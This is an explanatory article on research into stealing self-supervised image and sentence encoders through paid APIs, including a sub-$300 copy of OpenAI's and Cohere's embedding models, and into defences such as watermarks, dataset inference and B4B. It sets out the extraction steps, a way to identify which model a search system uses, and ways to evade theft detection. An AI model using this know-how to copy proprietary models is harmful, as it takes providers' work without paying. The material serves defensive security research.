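# SprintML's research on model stealing and dataset inference

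## How encoders are copied through an API

SprintML, short for secure, private, robust, interpretable and trustworthy machine learning, is a research group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Part of its work concerns a risk for companies that sell access to a machine-learning model over the internet, which is that customers can use the model's answers to build a copy. Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic lead the group, which they founded after both joined CISPA on 1 September 2023 (Koltermann, *Our new Faculty*, 2023). Some of the research is older than the group. Both leaders had been postdoctoral researchers in Toronto under Nicolas Papernot, and the 2022 papers on copying image encoders and detecting the copies come from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Boenisch is not an author on the first of these papers. A workshop paper on sentence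 encoders followed in 2023, before the group was founded.

### Encoders and the services that sell them

An encoder is a model that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a long vector of numbers, called a representation or embedding. A good encoder gives similar inputs similar vectors, so two photographs of dogs lie close together and a photograph of a truck lies further away. This makes the vectors useful for jobs the encoder's developer never had in mind, which are called downstream tasks. For example, a shop that wants to sort pictures of clothes can train a small classifier on the representations, with far fewer labelled examples than it would need to train a whole network.

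Most modern encoders are trained by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data and takes the training signal from the data itself. In one common method, the developer makes two altered versions of a photograph by cropping and recolouring it, then adjusts the network until both versions get nearly the same vector and other photographs get different ones. Because the data needs no labels, the training set can be very large. The computation is too expensive for many organisations, so companies such as OpenAI and Cohere sell representations through an API. The customer sends an input, pays a small fee and receives the vector, while the model stays on the company's servers.

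Model stealing, also called model extraction, means training a copy of a model from the answers it gives to queries. The original is called the victim. Dziedzic says in CISPA's *Our new Faculty* that some thieves want the model without spending the money and computing that went into it, while others want precise knowledge of the model so that they can attack it in further ways.

### The direct extraction attack

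*On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) presents several attacks on encoders and finds that the most direct kind works well. The attacker collects unlabelled images and sets up a local encoder whose output has the same number of dimensions as the victim's. The attacker sends each image to the API, which returns the victim's representation, and passes the same image through the local encoder. The attacker then measures the difference between the two vectors and adjusts the local encoder's weights to reduce it. After enough images, the local encoder produces representations similar to the victim's, and the attacker no longer needs the API.

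Everything depends on how one measures disagreement, and the measure is called the loss. Write vᵢ for the victim's representation of image i, sᵢ for the copy's, and N for the number of images. The mean squared error is, up to a constant factor,

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − vᵢ‖²

This loss measures how far each number in the copy's vector is from the corresponding number in the victim's. If the victim returns (3, 4) and the copy returns (3, 2), the squared error is 4. If the copy returns (6, 8), the error is 25, even though (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4) and differs only in length.

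InfoNCE is a loss that developers already used for self-supervised training. Applied to stealing, it takes in a simple form the shape

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ( exp(sim(sᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(sᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) )

where sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ, the temperature, is a small positive number that the attacker chooses. The fraction can be read as a guess. Given the copy's vector for image i, how much probability falls on the victim's vector for that same image, out of all N? A copy that cannot tell the images apart gets a loss of log N, and a copy that puts nearly all the probability in the right place gets a loss near zero. So InfoNCE rewards the copy for telling images apart in the way the victim does, and length does not matter to it: (6, 8) is as good as (3, 4). A lower temperature punishes near misses more heavily.

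### Why representations give away more than labels

Earlier research on model stealing mostly dealt with classifiers, which return a label or a short list of scores. A label from a ten-class classifier carries at most log₂ 10 bits of information, or about 3.3. The ImageNet encoder in the 2022 experiments returned 2,048 numbers for every image. With 250,000 queries, an attacker would get at most about 100 kilobytes of information from the classifier's labels, compared with 512 million numbers from the encoder.

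The raw count overstates the difference between a representation and a label, because the numbers in a representation depend on one another and many may matter little for any given task. But the two also differ in kind, since a label only places an image on one side of a boundary, while a representation also captures how the image relates to every other image the attacker has sent. Downstream tasks depend on these relations, including ones that no label names.

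Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues found that a copy trained on representations reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, while a copy trained on labels reached 66.9%. The gap of 8.6 points is much smaller than one would expect from the bit counts. A thief can already learn a good deal from labels alone, at least when the copy is judged on a task that resembles the labels.

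### How good the copies were

In the paper's most realistic experiment, the attackers targeted an encoder trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs. They sent 250,000 queries, about a fifth of the number of photographs, and then compared the accuracy of the original encoder and the copy on downstream tasks.

| Downstream task | Victim | Copy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
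| Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing) | 91.9% | 90.2% | 1.7 |
| CIFAR10 (ten kinds of object) | 90.3% | 80.0% | 10.3 |
| CIFAR100 (a hundred kinds of object) | 71.5% | 57.0% | 14.5 |

The copy loses the most accuracy on tasks that need fine distinctions. Even quite weak models do well on Fashion-MNIST, so the near-tie there is poor evidence of a faithful copy. CIFAR100 is a better test, and on it the copy keeps about four fifths of the victim's accuracy. That makes the copy useful to someone who paid for a quarter of a million queries, but it is clearly worse than the original.

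The set-up helps the attacker because the 250,000 images came from the victim's own training set, ImageNet. ImageNet is public, so a thief could do the same against a victim known to have used it, but a company that trained on private data would not be exposed in quite this way.

In a second experiment, the attackers sent 9,000 queries using images from the CIFAR10 test set, which holds 10,000 images. The paper reports "test accuracy" on CIFAR10 but does not state that the queried images were excluded. If they weren't, up to 90% of the images used to test the copy had also been used to train it to match the victim.

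Querying with the same images used for scoring could have helped the copy reproduce the victim's vectors unusually well on those images, which would pull its accuracy towards the victim's. The copy could not simply have memorised the right answers, because the attackers never saw the true labels during the theft. Other runs in the paper offer a partial check. In these, the attackers queried with SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that shares no images with CIFAR10, and accuracy on CIFAR10 was much lower, about 60% at 10,000 queries. Some of that drop must come from the content of the queries, since a copy trained on house numbers learns little about frogs and aeroplanes, and these runs cannot separate that effect from the effect of removing the overlap. The CIFAR10 figures for the 9,000-query attack are best read as an upper estimate. The ImageNet results in the table do not have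 this flaw, because the queries came from ImageNet and the scores from other datasets.

The paper also found that the defences then available for classifiers were inadequate for encoders and hard to adapt. For example, adding enough noise to the encoder's answers to spoil the copy also spoils the vectors for paying customers. A later defence, *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023), penalises only users whose queries cover an unusually large part of the encoder's output space.

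### From images to sentences

*Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend* (Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues, 2023) extends the attack to text. The victim models are transformers fine-tuned to turn a sentence into a vector. The attacker sees only the vectors the API returns and perhaps published details such as the model family. The attacker takes a public pre-trained transformer of the same family, or at least one with the same output size, and trains it on sentence pairs from public text until its vectors match the victim's.

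The paper claims that this took as few as one query for every 40 of the victim's training examples, and much less computation. The thief starts from a public pre-trained model, so much of the copy's command of language comes from that model rather than from the victim or the thief's own computation. The ratio therefore measures how few queries it takes to copy what the victim's developer added to such a model. That addition is still what matters to a seller of embeddings, since the public model is free to everyone.

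Tamber, Xian and Lin (2025), in *Can’t Hide Behind the API*, raised sharper objections to the evidence. The victims were research models built on the public models TinyBERT, BERT base and RoBERTa large, and fine-tuned on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The benchmark, SentEval, is older than BERT and comparatively simple. By their description, the attack also assumes full knowledge of the victim's architecture and training data, which a real API customer does not have. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, say the same attack needs only a matching output size and any open text. Under either description, the 2023 experiments left open whether the method would work on a commercial product whose maker does not disclose its details.

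### Copies of commercial models

Copying an encoder through its API works, within limits. Tamber and colleagues at the University of Waterloo attacked two live products, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, which return embeddings of 3,072 and 1,024 numbers per text. They sent passages and search queries from MS MARCO, a public dataset built from Bing searches, and trained BERT-based copies on up to 8.7 million of the returned embeddings. The embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Renting a graphics card for the 268 hours that the larger copy needed cost about $198 more, so each theft cost less than $300.

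Their loss was the cosine distance between the two vectors. Both services return vectors of length one, and for such vectors the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the mean squared error. They also tried an InfoNCE contrastive loss. With 100,000 training examples from Cohere's model, the cosine loss gave an average search score of 52.1, against 47.1 for the contrastive loss at one temperature and 21.2 at another. They did not tune the temperature carefully, so these scores are weak evidence against InfoNCE, but they do suggest that it is easy to set up badly.

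They measured search quality with nDCG@10, which scores the top ten results from 0 to 100. On searches like those in the training data, the larger copy of Cohere's model scored 71.8 and the original 71.1, while the copy of OpenAI's model scored 68.8 and the original 71.7. The copies did clearly worse than the originals on BEIR, a set of search tests from other fields such as medicine and finance, scoring 47.1 against 52.8 for Cohere's model and 46.7 against 52.5 for OpenAI's.

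These scores are less impressive given that, as the same paper notes, other researchers had already trained an embedding model from BERT base that scored 55.1 on a standard retrieval benchmark, where OpenAI and Cohere report 55.4 and 55.0. Someone who only wanted a good small search encoder had no need to steal one. But a copy is also compatible with the original. When the copy of Cohere's model encoded the search queries and Cohere's own model encoded the documents, the BEIR score was 51.9, less than a point below the original. A thief can therefore keep searching an index built with Cohere's model without paying for further queries. A thief could also study the copy to write web pages that rank undeservedly high in systems that use the original.

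Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. A copy of Cohere's model trained on 100,000 examples scored 67.5 on the familiar kind of search, while a copy of OpenAI's trained on 400,000 scored 64.9. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model is a variant of BERT, like their copies, partly because the company had published a BERT-type tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces for the model). They advise sellers to build on a base model that outsiders cannot guess and to publish fewer such details.

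Many search systems do not reveal which embedding model they use, but Raelijohn and colleagues have since shown that an outsider can often identify it from only the set of documents the system returns, without scores or ranking. The attacker runs the same search locally with each candidate model and rules out every candidate that returns a different set. The queries are strings of random characters and stray instructions such as "Short answer only", which fall in regions of the vector space where the models disagree. The method works only if the list of candidates includes the right model, and it does not reveal the architecture of a proprietary model. But an attacker who learns which commercial model a system uses also learns which API to query to copy it.

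Tamber and colleagues also trained one copy on both victims by joining their vectors end to end. It averaged 57.7 over six test collections, compared with 56.7 for the copy of Cohere's model alone and 55.0 for the copy of OpenAI's alone. Having two victims makes the question of which model a copy derives from harder to formulate, and harder still to answer.

### Marking a model, and testing for the mark

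Since stopping the theft is difficult, an owner can instead try to recognise the copy afterwards. Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues proposed a watermark for sentence encoders in which the owner also trains the encoder on secret downstream tasks. A copy trained to reproduce the encoder's vectors should learn to do those tasks too, while an independently trained encoder should not. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) assumes the same kind of thief, who collects embeddings for a large amount of unlabelled text and trains a competing service on them, but it puts the watermark in the vectors that the API returns instead of in the model's training.

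A watermark gives the owner statistical evidence that an encoder was copied, but it does not prevent copying. Suppose that a secret task has two possible answers and that an encoder with no connection to the owner's gets half of them right by chance. The owner tests a suspect encoder on 100 sentences, and it gets 65 right. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent and its score is therefore luck. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true. Here, it is the chance of getting 65 or more right by guessing, which is about 0.002. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, say 0.01, the owner rejects the null hypothesis and calls the suspect a copy.

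The test can falsely accuse an innocent developer. With a threshold of 0.01, this happens for about one independent encoder in a hundred, so an owner who tests 200 unrelated services should expect about two false accusations. A p-value of 0.002 does not mean there is a 0.2% chance that the suspect is innocent, because that chance also depends on how common theft is among the models tested. The calculation also requires knowing how an independent encoder would score. If any decent encoder can do the secret task, a rival's independently trained encoder will pass too, and the p-value will be small even though nothing was stolen.

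A mark of this kind also has to be in place before the theft, so it can't help an owner who released an encoder without one. In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues instead looked for evidence in the encoder's training data, which every owner already has.

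## Proving that an encoder was copied

Dataset inference is a statistical test of whether a model derives from a given dataset. Pratyush Maini, Mohammad Yaghini and Nicolas Papernot introduced it for classifiers in 2021. The test pools evidence from many data points, unlike membership inference, which tests whether one data point was in a model's training set. A well-trained model behaves almost the same on its training images as on new ones, so the owner can learn very little from a single image, but the small differences add up over many images.

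### The test for classifiers

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. Training tends to push these boundaries away from the training images, so training images lie further from a boundary than unseen images do. A copy trained on the classifier's outputs reproduces its boundaries, so the original training images also lie further from the copy's boundaries, even if the thief never saw them.

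*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how an owner can measure this distance through an API. The owner takes an image, adds noise to it step by step in one random direction, and counts the steps until the classifier's answer changes. Repeating this in many directions gives a list of distances for the image. The owner collects these lists from their own classifier for private training images and public images, and trains a small regression model to distinguish the two. The owner then collects lists from the suspect classifier, scores them with the regression model, and tests whether the private images score higher on average. Maini and colleagues found that 10 private images could be enough for 95% confidence, though measuring 100 images can take up to 30,000 queries.

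A toy model from the 2021 work shows why one image is not enough. Suppose that every image has a label y, either +1 or −1, and consists of a signal y·u, where u is a fixed vector, and D numbers of pure noise, z, each with variance σ². A simple linear classifier trained on m images has the margin

y·f(x) = m‖u‖² + Σᵢ y yᵢ (zᵢ · z)

where the sum runs over the training images. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and grows with the distance from the boundary. For an unseen image, every term in the sum averages zero. For a training image, one of the terms is the image's own noise multiplied by itself, which averages Dσ². Training images therefore have margins that are larger by Dσ² on average. But the rest of the sum varies from image to image with a standard deviation of about √(mD)·σ², which is bigger than Dσ² whenever there are more training images than noise dimensions. Averaging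 over k images shrinks that variation by a factor of √k and leaves the difference of Dσ² as it was.

### Two substitutes that fell short

Encoders learn without labels and have no decision boundaries, so this test does not work on them. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* tried two substitutes.

One method was a watermark based on rotation. During training, the owner makes two versions of each image, rotating one by between 0 and 180 degrees and the other by between 180 and 360. A small network, the predictor, uses an image's representation to predict which range its angle came from. The owner trains the encoder and the predictor together, so that the representations carry information about rotation as well as content. To check a suspect encoder, the owner feeds its representations of rotated images to the predictor. If the encoder is unrelated,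 the predictor should be right about 50% of the time.

The watermark transferred to copies, which scored between 54% and 64% when the thief had not rotated the query images and up to 79% when the thief had. These margins over chance are small, but they are statistically clear over many images. Copies made with only 10,000 queries gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. The main drawback is that adding the watermark to a large encoder already in service would require the owner to retrain it, which is expensive.

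Another weakness, which the experiments do not address, is that the predictor needs the numbers in a vector to be in the victim's order. A thief who shuffled them would probably bring the score back to chance. The owner could train a new predictor on the shuffled vectors, but then any encoder that captures rotation would pass, and predicting rotation is a known method of self-supervised training.

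The other substitute still used dataset inference, but replaced the distance from a boundary with the training loss, which should be lower on images from the training set. The signal was very weak. Self-supervised encoders trained on ImageNet and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, gave p-values between 0.79 and 1.0 even when the researchers tested them against their own training data. The measure was also erratic for an ImageNet model trained with labels, giving a p-value of 10⁻⁵ with 64 images but 0.81 and 0.99 in two runs with 256 images. The researchers suspect that encoders overfit less because self-supervised training heavily crops and recolours images.

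### A test on the density of representations

Later in 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues found a stronger signal in where an encoder places its representations. An encoder has seen all of its training images, so it should place any two batches of them in much the same way, while unseen images should land in slightly different places. The difference is tiny for any one image. To measure it over many, the arbiter, a trusted third party who runs the test in an ownership dispute, goes through these steps:

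1. Split the victim's private training data into two parts, P1 and P2.
2. Pass P2 through the suspect encoder and fit a Gaussian mixture to the representations.
3. Pass P1 through the same encoder, along with held-out data N, which comes from the same distribution but played no part in training.
4. Calculate the log-likelihood of each of these representations under the mixture, and average it over P1 and over N.
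5. Test whether the average for P1 is significantly higher than the average for N.

A Gaussian mixture describes a cloud of points as a sum of bell-shaped clusters,

p(h) = Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

where each cluster k has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and a spread Σₖ. The value p(h) is high where representations are dense, and its logarithm is the log-likelihood. The team used 10 clusters for encoders trained on CIFAR10 and SVHN, and 50 for ImageNet. For the smaller datasets they fitted the mixture to half of the training images and kept the other half as P1. For ImageNet each part had 100,000 images.

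Write u_P for the average log-likelihood over P1 and u_N for the average over N. The null hypothesis is u_P ≤ u_N, meaning that the suspect does not find the private images any more typical than new ones. A one-sided t-test compares the difference with its own uncertainty, which in the usual form gives

t = (u_P − u_N) / √(s_P²/n_P + s_N²/n_N)

where s² is the variance of the log-likelihoods in a group and n is the number of images in it. If the p-value is below 0.05, the arbiter concludes that the encoder derives from the victim's data. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, which does not clear the suspect.

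Dziedzic and colleagues assume that the arbiter, such as a law-enforcement body, has full access to the private training data and to every encoder involved. The calculation uses only representations, so the arbiter could in principle query the suspect's API instead, but that would mean sending tens of thousands of the owner's private images to the suspected thief.

The test also requires held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. SVHN's original training and test sets differ, so even an encoder that wasn't copied might represent them differently. The team therefore merged the two sets and drew a random 80% for training. An owner would have to set aside a random sample before training the encoder, so dataset inference needs some preparation, though much less than a watermark.

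### How well it worked

The table shows p-values from the NeurIPS conference version of the paper, each averaged over three trials. The copies of the CIFAR10 and SVHN encoders were made with 50,000 queries, and the copies of the ImageNet encoder with between 50,000 and 250,000.

| Encoder tested | CIFAR10 victim | SVHN victim | ImageNet victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 6 × 10⁻⁸² | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
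| Copy made with SVHN queries | 0.040 | 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.0003 |
| Copy made with CIFAR10 queries | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Copy made with STL10 queries | 0.010 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0001 |
| Copy made with ImageNet queries | 0.006 | 0.010 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| CIFAR10-query copy, numbers shuffled | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| CIFAR10-query copy, zeros added | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR10-query copy, linear transformation | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.006 | 0.008 |
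| Independent, trained on CIFAR100 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.075 |
| Independent, trained on SVHN or CIFAR10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Every copy falls below 0.05 and every independent encoder stays above it. The disguises have little effect because the arbiter fits a new mixture to the vectors the suspect encoder returns. If a thief shuffles the numbers in every vector the same way, the clusters' coordinates are shuffled too, so the likelihoods stay the same.

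For each victim, the smallest p-value among the undisguised copies is for the one made with the victim's own training images. A thief would not have those images if they were secret, so the other copies are more realistic. For the CIFAR10 victim, their p-values are 0.040, 0.010 and 0.006. These are below the threshold but are modest evidence for a serious accusation, especially if the owner has tested many competitors.

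The p-value also depends on the number of queries used to make the copy. In the preprint, copies of the SVHN encoder made with CIFAR10 images have p-values of 0.062 at 9,000 queries, 0.006 at 10,000 and about 10⁻¹⁷ at 50,000. The test would miss the first copy and detect the second, although simple classifiers built on them recognise house numbers almost equally well, with 71.5% and 72.3% accuracy. The published version gives a p-value of 0.0002 for the copy made with 50,000 queries. The verdict is the same, but the two values for this experiment differ by 13 orders of magnitude, which is a good reason not to read much into the exponents.

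The published version shows how the number of queries affects the result only for the ImageNet encoder, and the trend is uneven. With ImageNet images as queries, the p-value was 0.11 at 30,000 queries, 0.004 at 40,000, and below 0.001 from 50,000 on. With CIFAR10 images, it was 0.003 at 9,000 queries, 0.092 at 30,000, 0.073 at 40,000, and 0.0001 at 50,000. Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that an owner can claim an ImageNet encoder once the thief has used 50,000 to 100,000 queries. The lower figure is about 4% of the training set. Copies that the test misses tend to perform poorly. In the earlier extraction experiments, a copy made with 50,000 ImageNet queries reached 65% on CIFAR10, compared with 90% for the original.

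### Measuring how close a copy is

Dziedzic and colleagues also proposed two scores for how faithful a copy is, so nobody has to judge it by its performance on a single downstream task. They calculate both on 20,000 of the victim's training images, after centring the representations and scaling them to unit length.

The cosine score is the average absolute cosine between the victim's vector and the suspect's vector for the same image. It is 1 for identical encoders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The mutual information score measures how much one encoder's representations reveal about the other's. It starts from

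I(v, s) = H(v) + H(s) − H(v, s)

where H(v) and H(s) are the entropies, or spreads, of the two sets of representations and H(v, s) is the entropy of the vectors joined end to end. The team then rescales the result so that a randomly initialised network scores 0 and the victim compared with itself scores 1.

The two scores have different weaknesses. A copy of the SVHN encoder made with CIFAR10 queries had a cosine score of 0.69, while the independent encoders scored below 0.01. But when the thief shuffled the numbers in the copy's vectors, its cosine score dropped to 0.003, lower than the scores of the independent encoders. Mutual information doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so the shuffled copy still scored 0.94. However, both independent encoders scored 0.90, and a difference of 0.04 is too small to support an accusation. The team attributes the independent encoders' high scores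 to the approximation they used to estimate entropy from a limited number of images.

### Stolen model or shared data

Dataset inference detects that an encoder descends from a dataset, but it can't show an arbiter whether the encoder was copied through the API or trained directly on the same images. Either encoder should fail the test, and Dziedzic and colleagues count both as derivatives of the data. They also suggest using the method to check whether a provider's encoder contains sensitive images from social media. But an owner who wants to prove model theft needs to distinguish copying from direct training. ImageNet is public, so anyone who trained an encoder on it from scratch would appear to have stolen one. Evidence that an encoder derives from the data can prove theft only if the data was secret and no one else had a right to it.

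The cosine score could help to close this gap. The meaning of each number in a vector depends largely on the random weights from which training starts, so two encoders trained separately on the same images should still produce unrelated vectors. In a small comparison, the extraction paper reports a raw distance of 34.1 between the representations of a CIFAR10 encoder and those of a second encoder with the same training data and architecture but a different random start. A copy made with 50,000 queries and the mean squared error was much closer, at 14.6. A copy made with InfoNCE was further away, at 40, probably because InfoNCE ignores the length of vectors, a problem that the later cosine score avoids. A high cosine score is therefore good evidence that someone copied the model itself, but a low score doesn't rule out copying, since a thief can easily shuffle the numbers in each vector.

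It is harder to tell whether the test would wrongly flag a rival's encoder trained on different data of the same sort. Szyller and colleagues found that the original test for classifiers makes this mistake. They split the CIFAR10 training set into two halves of 25,000 images and trained the victim on one half and an independent model on the other. With 10 private images, the average p-value for the independent model was about 10⁻⁸, which wrongly marks it as stolen, and the p-value fell further as they used more images. On CIFAR100 it was about 0.01. Maini and colleagues had missed the problem because they trained their independent model on the same public images that they used to train the regression model.

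Szyller and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. In the toy model, an owner who sets the threshold halfway, at a margin difference of Dσ²/2, wrongly accuses an independent classifier with probability

1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10 noise dimensions and 50,000 training images, this is 49% for 10 private images and still 31% for 10,000. More noise dimensions would reduce the errors, but in the setting they analyse, where the signal is weak, that also ruins the classifier: with 1,000 dimensions its accuracy is at most 62%.

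This formula describes a fixed threshold, however, whereas a t-test with too few images is usually inconclusive. If the private and public images are interchangeable for an independent model, the test should wrongly identify that model as a copy only 5% of the time, however similar the two owners' data are. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ means that the images were not interchangeable. Perhaps CIFAR10's training and test sets differ slightly, or the regression model had overfitted to its training images. Szyller and colleagues gave the regression model more data and then more layers, but neither change eliminated the false positives.

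In theory, the encoder test is better protected against both problems, because it has no regression model carried over from the victim and a random split makes the held-out images interchangeable with the private ones. But the published experiments do not show that this is enough, because all the independent encoders were trained on other datasets, which makes them easy to recognize as innocent. One still came close to being flagged, with a p-value of 0.075 against the ImageNet victim. That would be unremarkable in a single trial, since at least one of six innocent encoders would score that low about 37% of the time. An average of three trials should be that low less often, unless the trials shared most of their data. Training an encoder on one half of a dataset and testing it against the other half would be a much better check.

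Thieves can also try to evade the test. Szyller and colleagues studied a thief who steals the training set itself, which should be the easiest case to catch. Their thief used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to give the same answer when someone adds small, carefully chosen disturbances to an image. This evens out the distances to the boundary. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR10 and 0.43 on CIFAR100, so the test did not detect the theft, but the thief's classifier lost 6 and 13 points of accuracy, respectively.

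For encoders, further training seems to have a similar effect. In the preprint of the encoder paper, the team continued training a copy of the SVHN encoder on 50,000 CIFAR10 images with ordinary self-supervised training. After 10 passes the p-value was still about 10⁻⁵, but after 25 it was 0.68. That much training probably overwrites some of what the thief stole, but it requires no labels or knowledge of the victim's data.

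More recent work tests only whether an encoder was trained on the protected data, without claiming that a model was stolen. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pretrained Models*, presented at ICLR 2025, calls its method the first of its kind for encoders trained by contrasting images, and reports p-values well below 0.05 for encoders that used the protected data. Earlier methods for verifying dataset ownership mostly dealt with models trained on labels, and required the owner to watermark the dataset before releasing it. The claim to be first is true only if the 2022 test is counted as a defence against model theft, since that test also looks for traces of a dataset in an encoder and leaves the data unaltered.

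## B4B: making copying costly while it happens

Watermarks and dataset inference help an owner only after a model has been copied. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, presented at NeurIPS 2023 by Jan Dubiński, Stanisław Pawlak and colleagues including Boenisch and Dziedzic, is designed to degrade the copy while the thief is still making it. The provider tracks how much of the encoder's output space each account's representations cover, and adds more noise to its answers as this coverage grows.

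### Why the older defences did not fit

The obvious way to spoil a copy is to add random noise to every answer. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* reports a small trial in which this lowered a copy's performance by up to 10% and honest users' performance by 1 to 2%. Dubiński and colleagues ran a larger comparison, adding noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each number in a vector. At σ = 0.1, accuracy stayed almost the same for both copies and honest users. At σ = 10, the CIFAR10 accuracy of a copy made with 50,000 queries fell from 65.2% to 36.3%, but honest users' accuracy also fell, from 90.4% to 65.1%.

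Prediction poisoning, a cleverer version for classifiers, adds noise that disrupts the training of a copy but leaves honest users' results unchanged. An encoder's provider would have to simulate both the thief's copy and the classifiers that customers build on the representations to do the same. The provider would also need the labels for those classifiers, which customers never send.

Other defences try to detect suspicious queries, which requires some idea of what normal queries look like. An encoder's customers may reasonably send almost any kind of image, and a thief can also send ordinary photographs. The provider can detect a thief who sends two altered versions of the same picture by spotting the near-duplicates, but the direct extraction attack doesn't require such pairs.

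Calibrated proof-of-work, which Dziedzic, Kaleem, Lu and Papernot presented at ICLR 2022, makes a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The computer has to find a suffix for a given string so that the hash of the combined string begins with a set number of zero bits, and each extra zero bit doubles the expected work. Customers get harder puzzles if their queries reveal more about the model than an honest user's would. For a classifier, the provider can estimate how much a query reveals by using the class probabilities, for instance their entropy. The numbers in a representation aren't probabilities, so the provider can't do the same calculation with them.

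### Measuring coverage with buckets

B4B needs only the representations. It relies on the observation that representations of pictures for one downstream task, such as house numbers, occupy a small region of the output space, and that different tasks occupy different regions. A thief who wants to copy the whole encoder therefore has to send queries that cover many regions.

To measure this, the provider uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into a fixed number of buckets so that similar vectors tend to share one. Dubiński and colleagues built theirs from random projections. In the usual form of this method, the provider draws 12 random directions and notes, for each one, whether the vector points towards it or away from it. Twelve yes-or-no answers give 2¹², or 4,096, possible buckets. Two vectors separated by an angle of θ degrees get the same 12 answers with probability

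(1 − θ/180)¹²

which is about 50% at 10 degrees and less than 1% at 60. An account's coverage, E, is the share of the 4,096 buckets that contain at least one of its vectors.

The share of buckets filled depends on how many there are. ImageNet queries filled all 256 buckets after about 50,000 queries, but never filled more than 40% of 16,384. With 4,096 buckets, the downstream tasks filled less than 30% after 50,000 queries, while ImageNet filled 80% after about 100,000. The record takes little memory because it needs only one yes-or-no entry per bucket for each account. Comparing every pair of vectors would give a similar measure, but the work would grow with the square of the number of queries.

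### Turning coverage into noise

The provider then converts coverage into a noise level:

σ = λ(exp(ln(α/λ) · E/β) − 1)

β is the coverage that the provider considers too high, α is the noise at that point, and λ is a small number that keeps the curve flat near zero. In the main experiments, λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8. Apart from the −1, the formula reduces to 10^(−6(1 − E/0.8)), so the noise grows tenfold with every 13 percentage points of coverage. It is about 0.0002 at 30% coverage, 0.006 at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%. Dubiński and colleagues found that accuracy on their downstream tasks fell to random guessing at a σ of roughly 0.5, which an account reaches at 76% coverage. An honest user below 30% coverage gets less than a thousandth of that noise.

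This threshold is hard to reconcile with the fixed-noise comparison, in which honest users still reached 65.1% on CIFAR10 with 20 times as much noise. The paper does not explain the difference. Perhaps the lower figure comes from classifiers trained on clean vectors and tested on noisy ones, since a classifier trained on noisy vectors can learn to average some of the noise away. In any case, a provider could not simply adopt the published settings, because the team had to raise α to 1,000 for DINO, a second encoder whose vectors are about a thousand times longer.

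As alternatives to noise, the team suggests charging more money, imposing a delay, or requiring proof-of-work, with the size of the penalty depending on coverage. These penalties would leave the representations intact, which would suit a customer who has an honest reason for high coverage and is willing to accept the penalty.

### A different version for each account

A thief could keep each account's coverage low by splitting the queries among several accounts (sybil accounts). B4B therefore changes the vectors differently for each account. It can shuffle the numbers, insert constants, apply a random affine transformation (a matrix multiplication followed by a shift), or convert the vector into a string of zeros and ones. Vectors from two accounts then can't be combined directly, so the thief has to learn how to convert one account's vectors to match the other's, using images sent through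 both.

A customer who trains a linear classifier loses little accuracy, because the classifier's weights can compensate for an affine change. On CIFAR10, accuracy went from 90.41% to 90.24% with the affine transformation and to 88.78% with the binary one. The binary version was the hardest to translate between accounts, but it also reduced accuracy the most for honest users on harder tasks. With DINO, it lowered accuracy on house numbers from 70.7% to 59.5%.

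### What the defence achieved

The main experiments used the affine transformation and an encoder trained on ImageNet. The thief queried the encoder with images from ImageNet or from LAION-5B, a collection of image-text pairs from the web. Each cell shows accuracy without the defence, then with it.

| User | CIFAR10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 90.4% → 90.2% | 75.5% → 75.0% | 91.2% → 91.7% |
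| Copy, 50,000 ImageNet queries | 65.2% → 35.7% | 63.1% → 19.7% | 88.5% → 70.0% |
| Copy, 100,000 ImageNet queries | 68.1% → 12.0% | 61.5% → 20.0% | 89.0% → 69.6% |
| Copy, 100,000 LAION queries | 64.9% → 41.0% | 59.0% → 34.4% | 84.5% → 72.9% |

Honest users lost almost no accuracy. They got 90.24% on CIFAR10, the same as with the affine transformation alone, so the noise itself doesn't seem to have lowered their accuracy.

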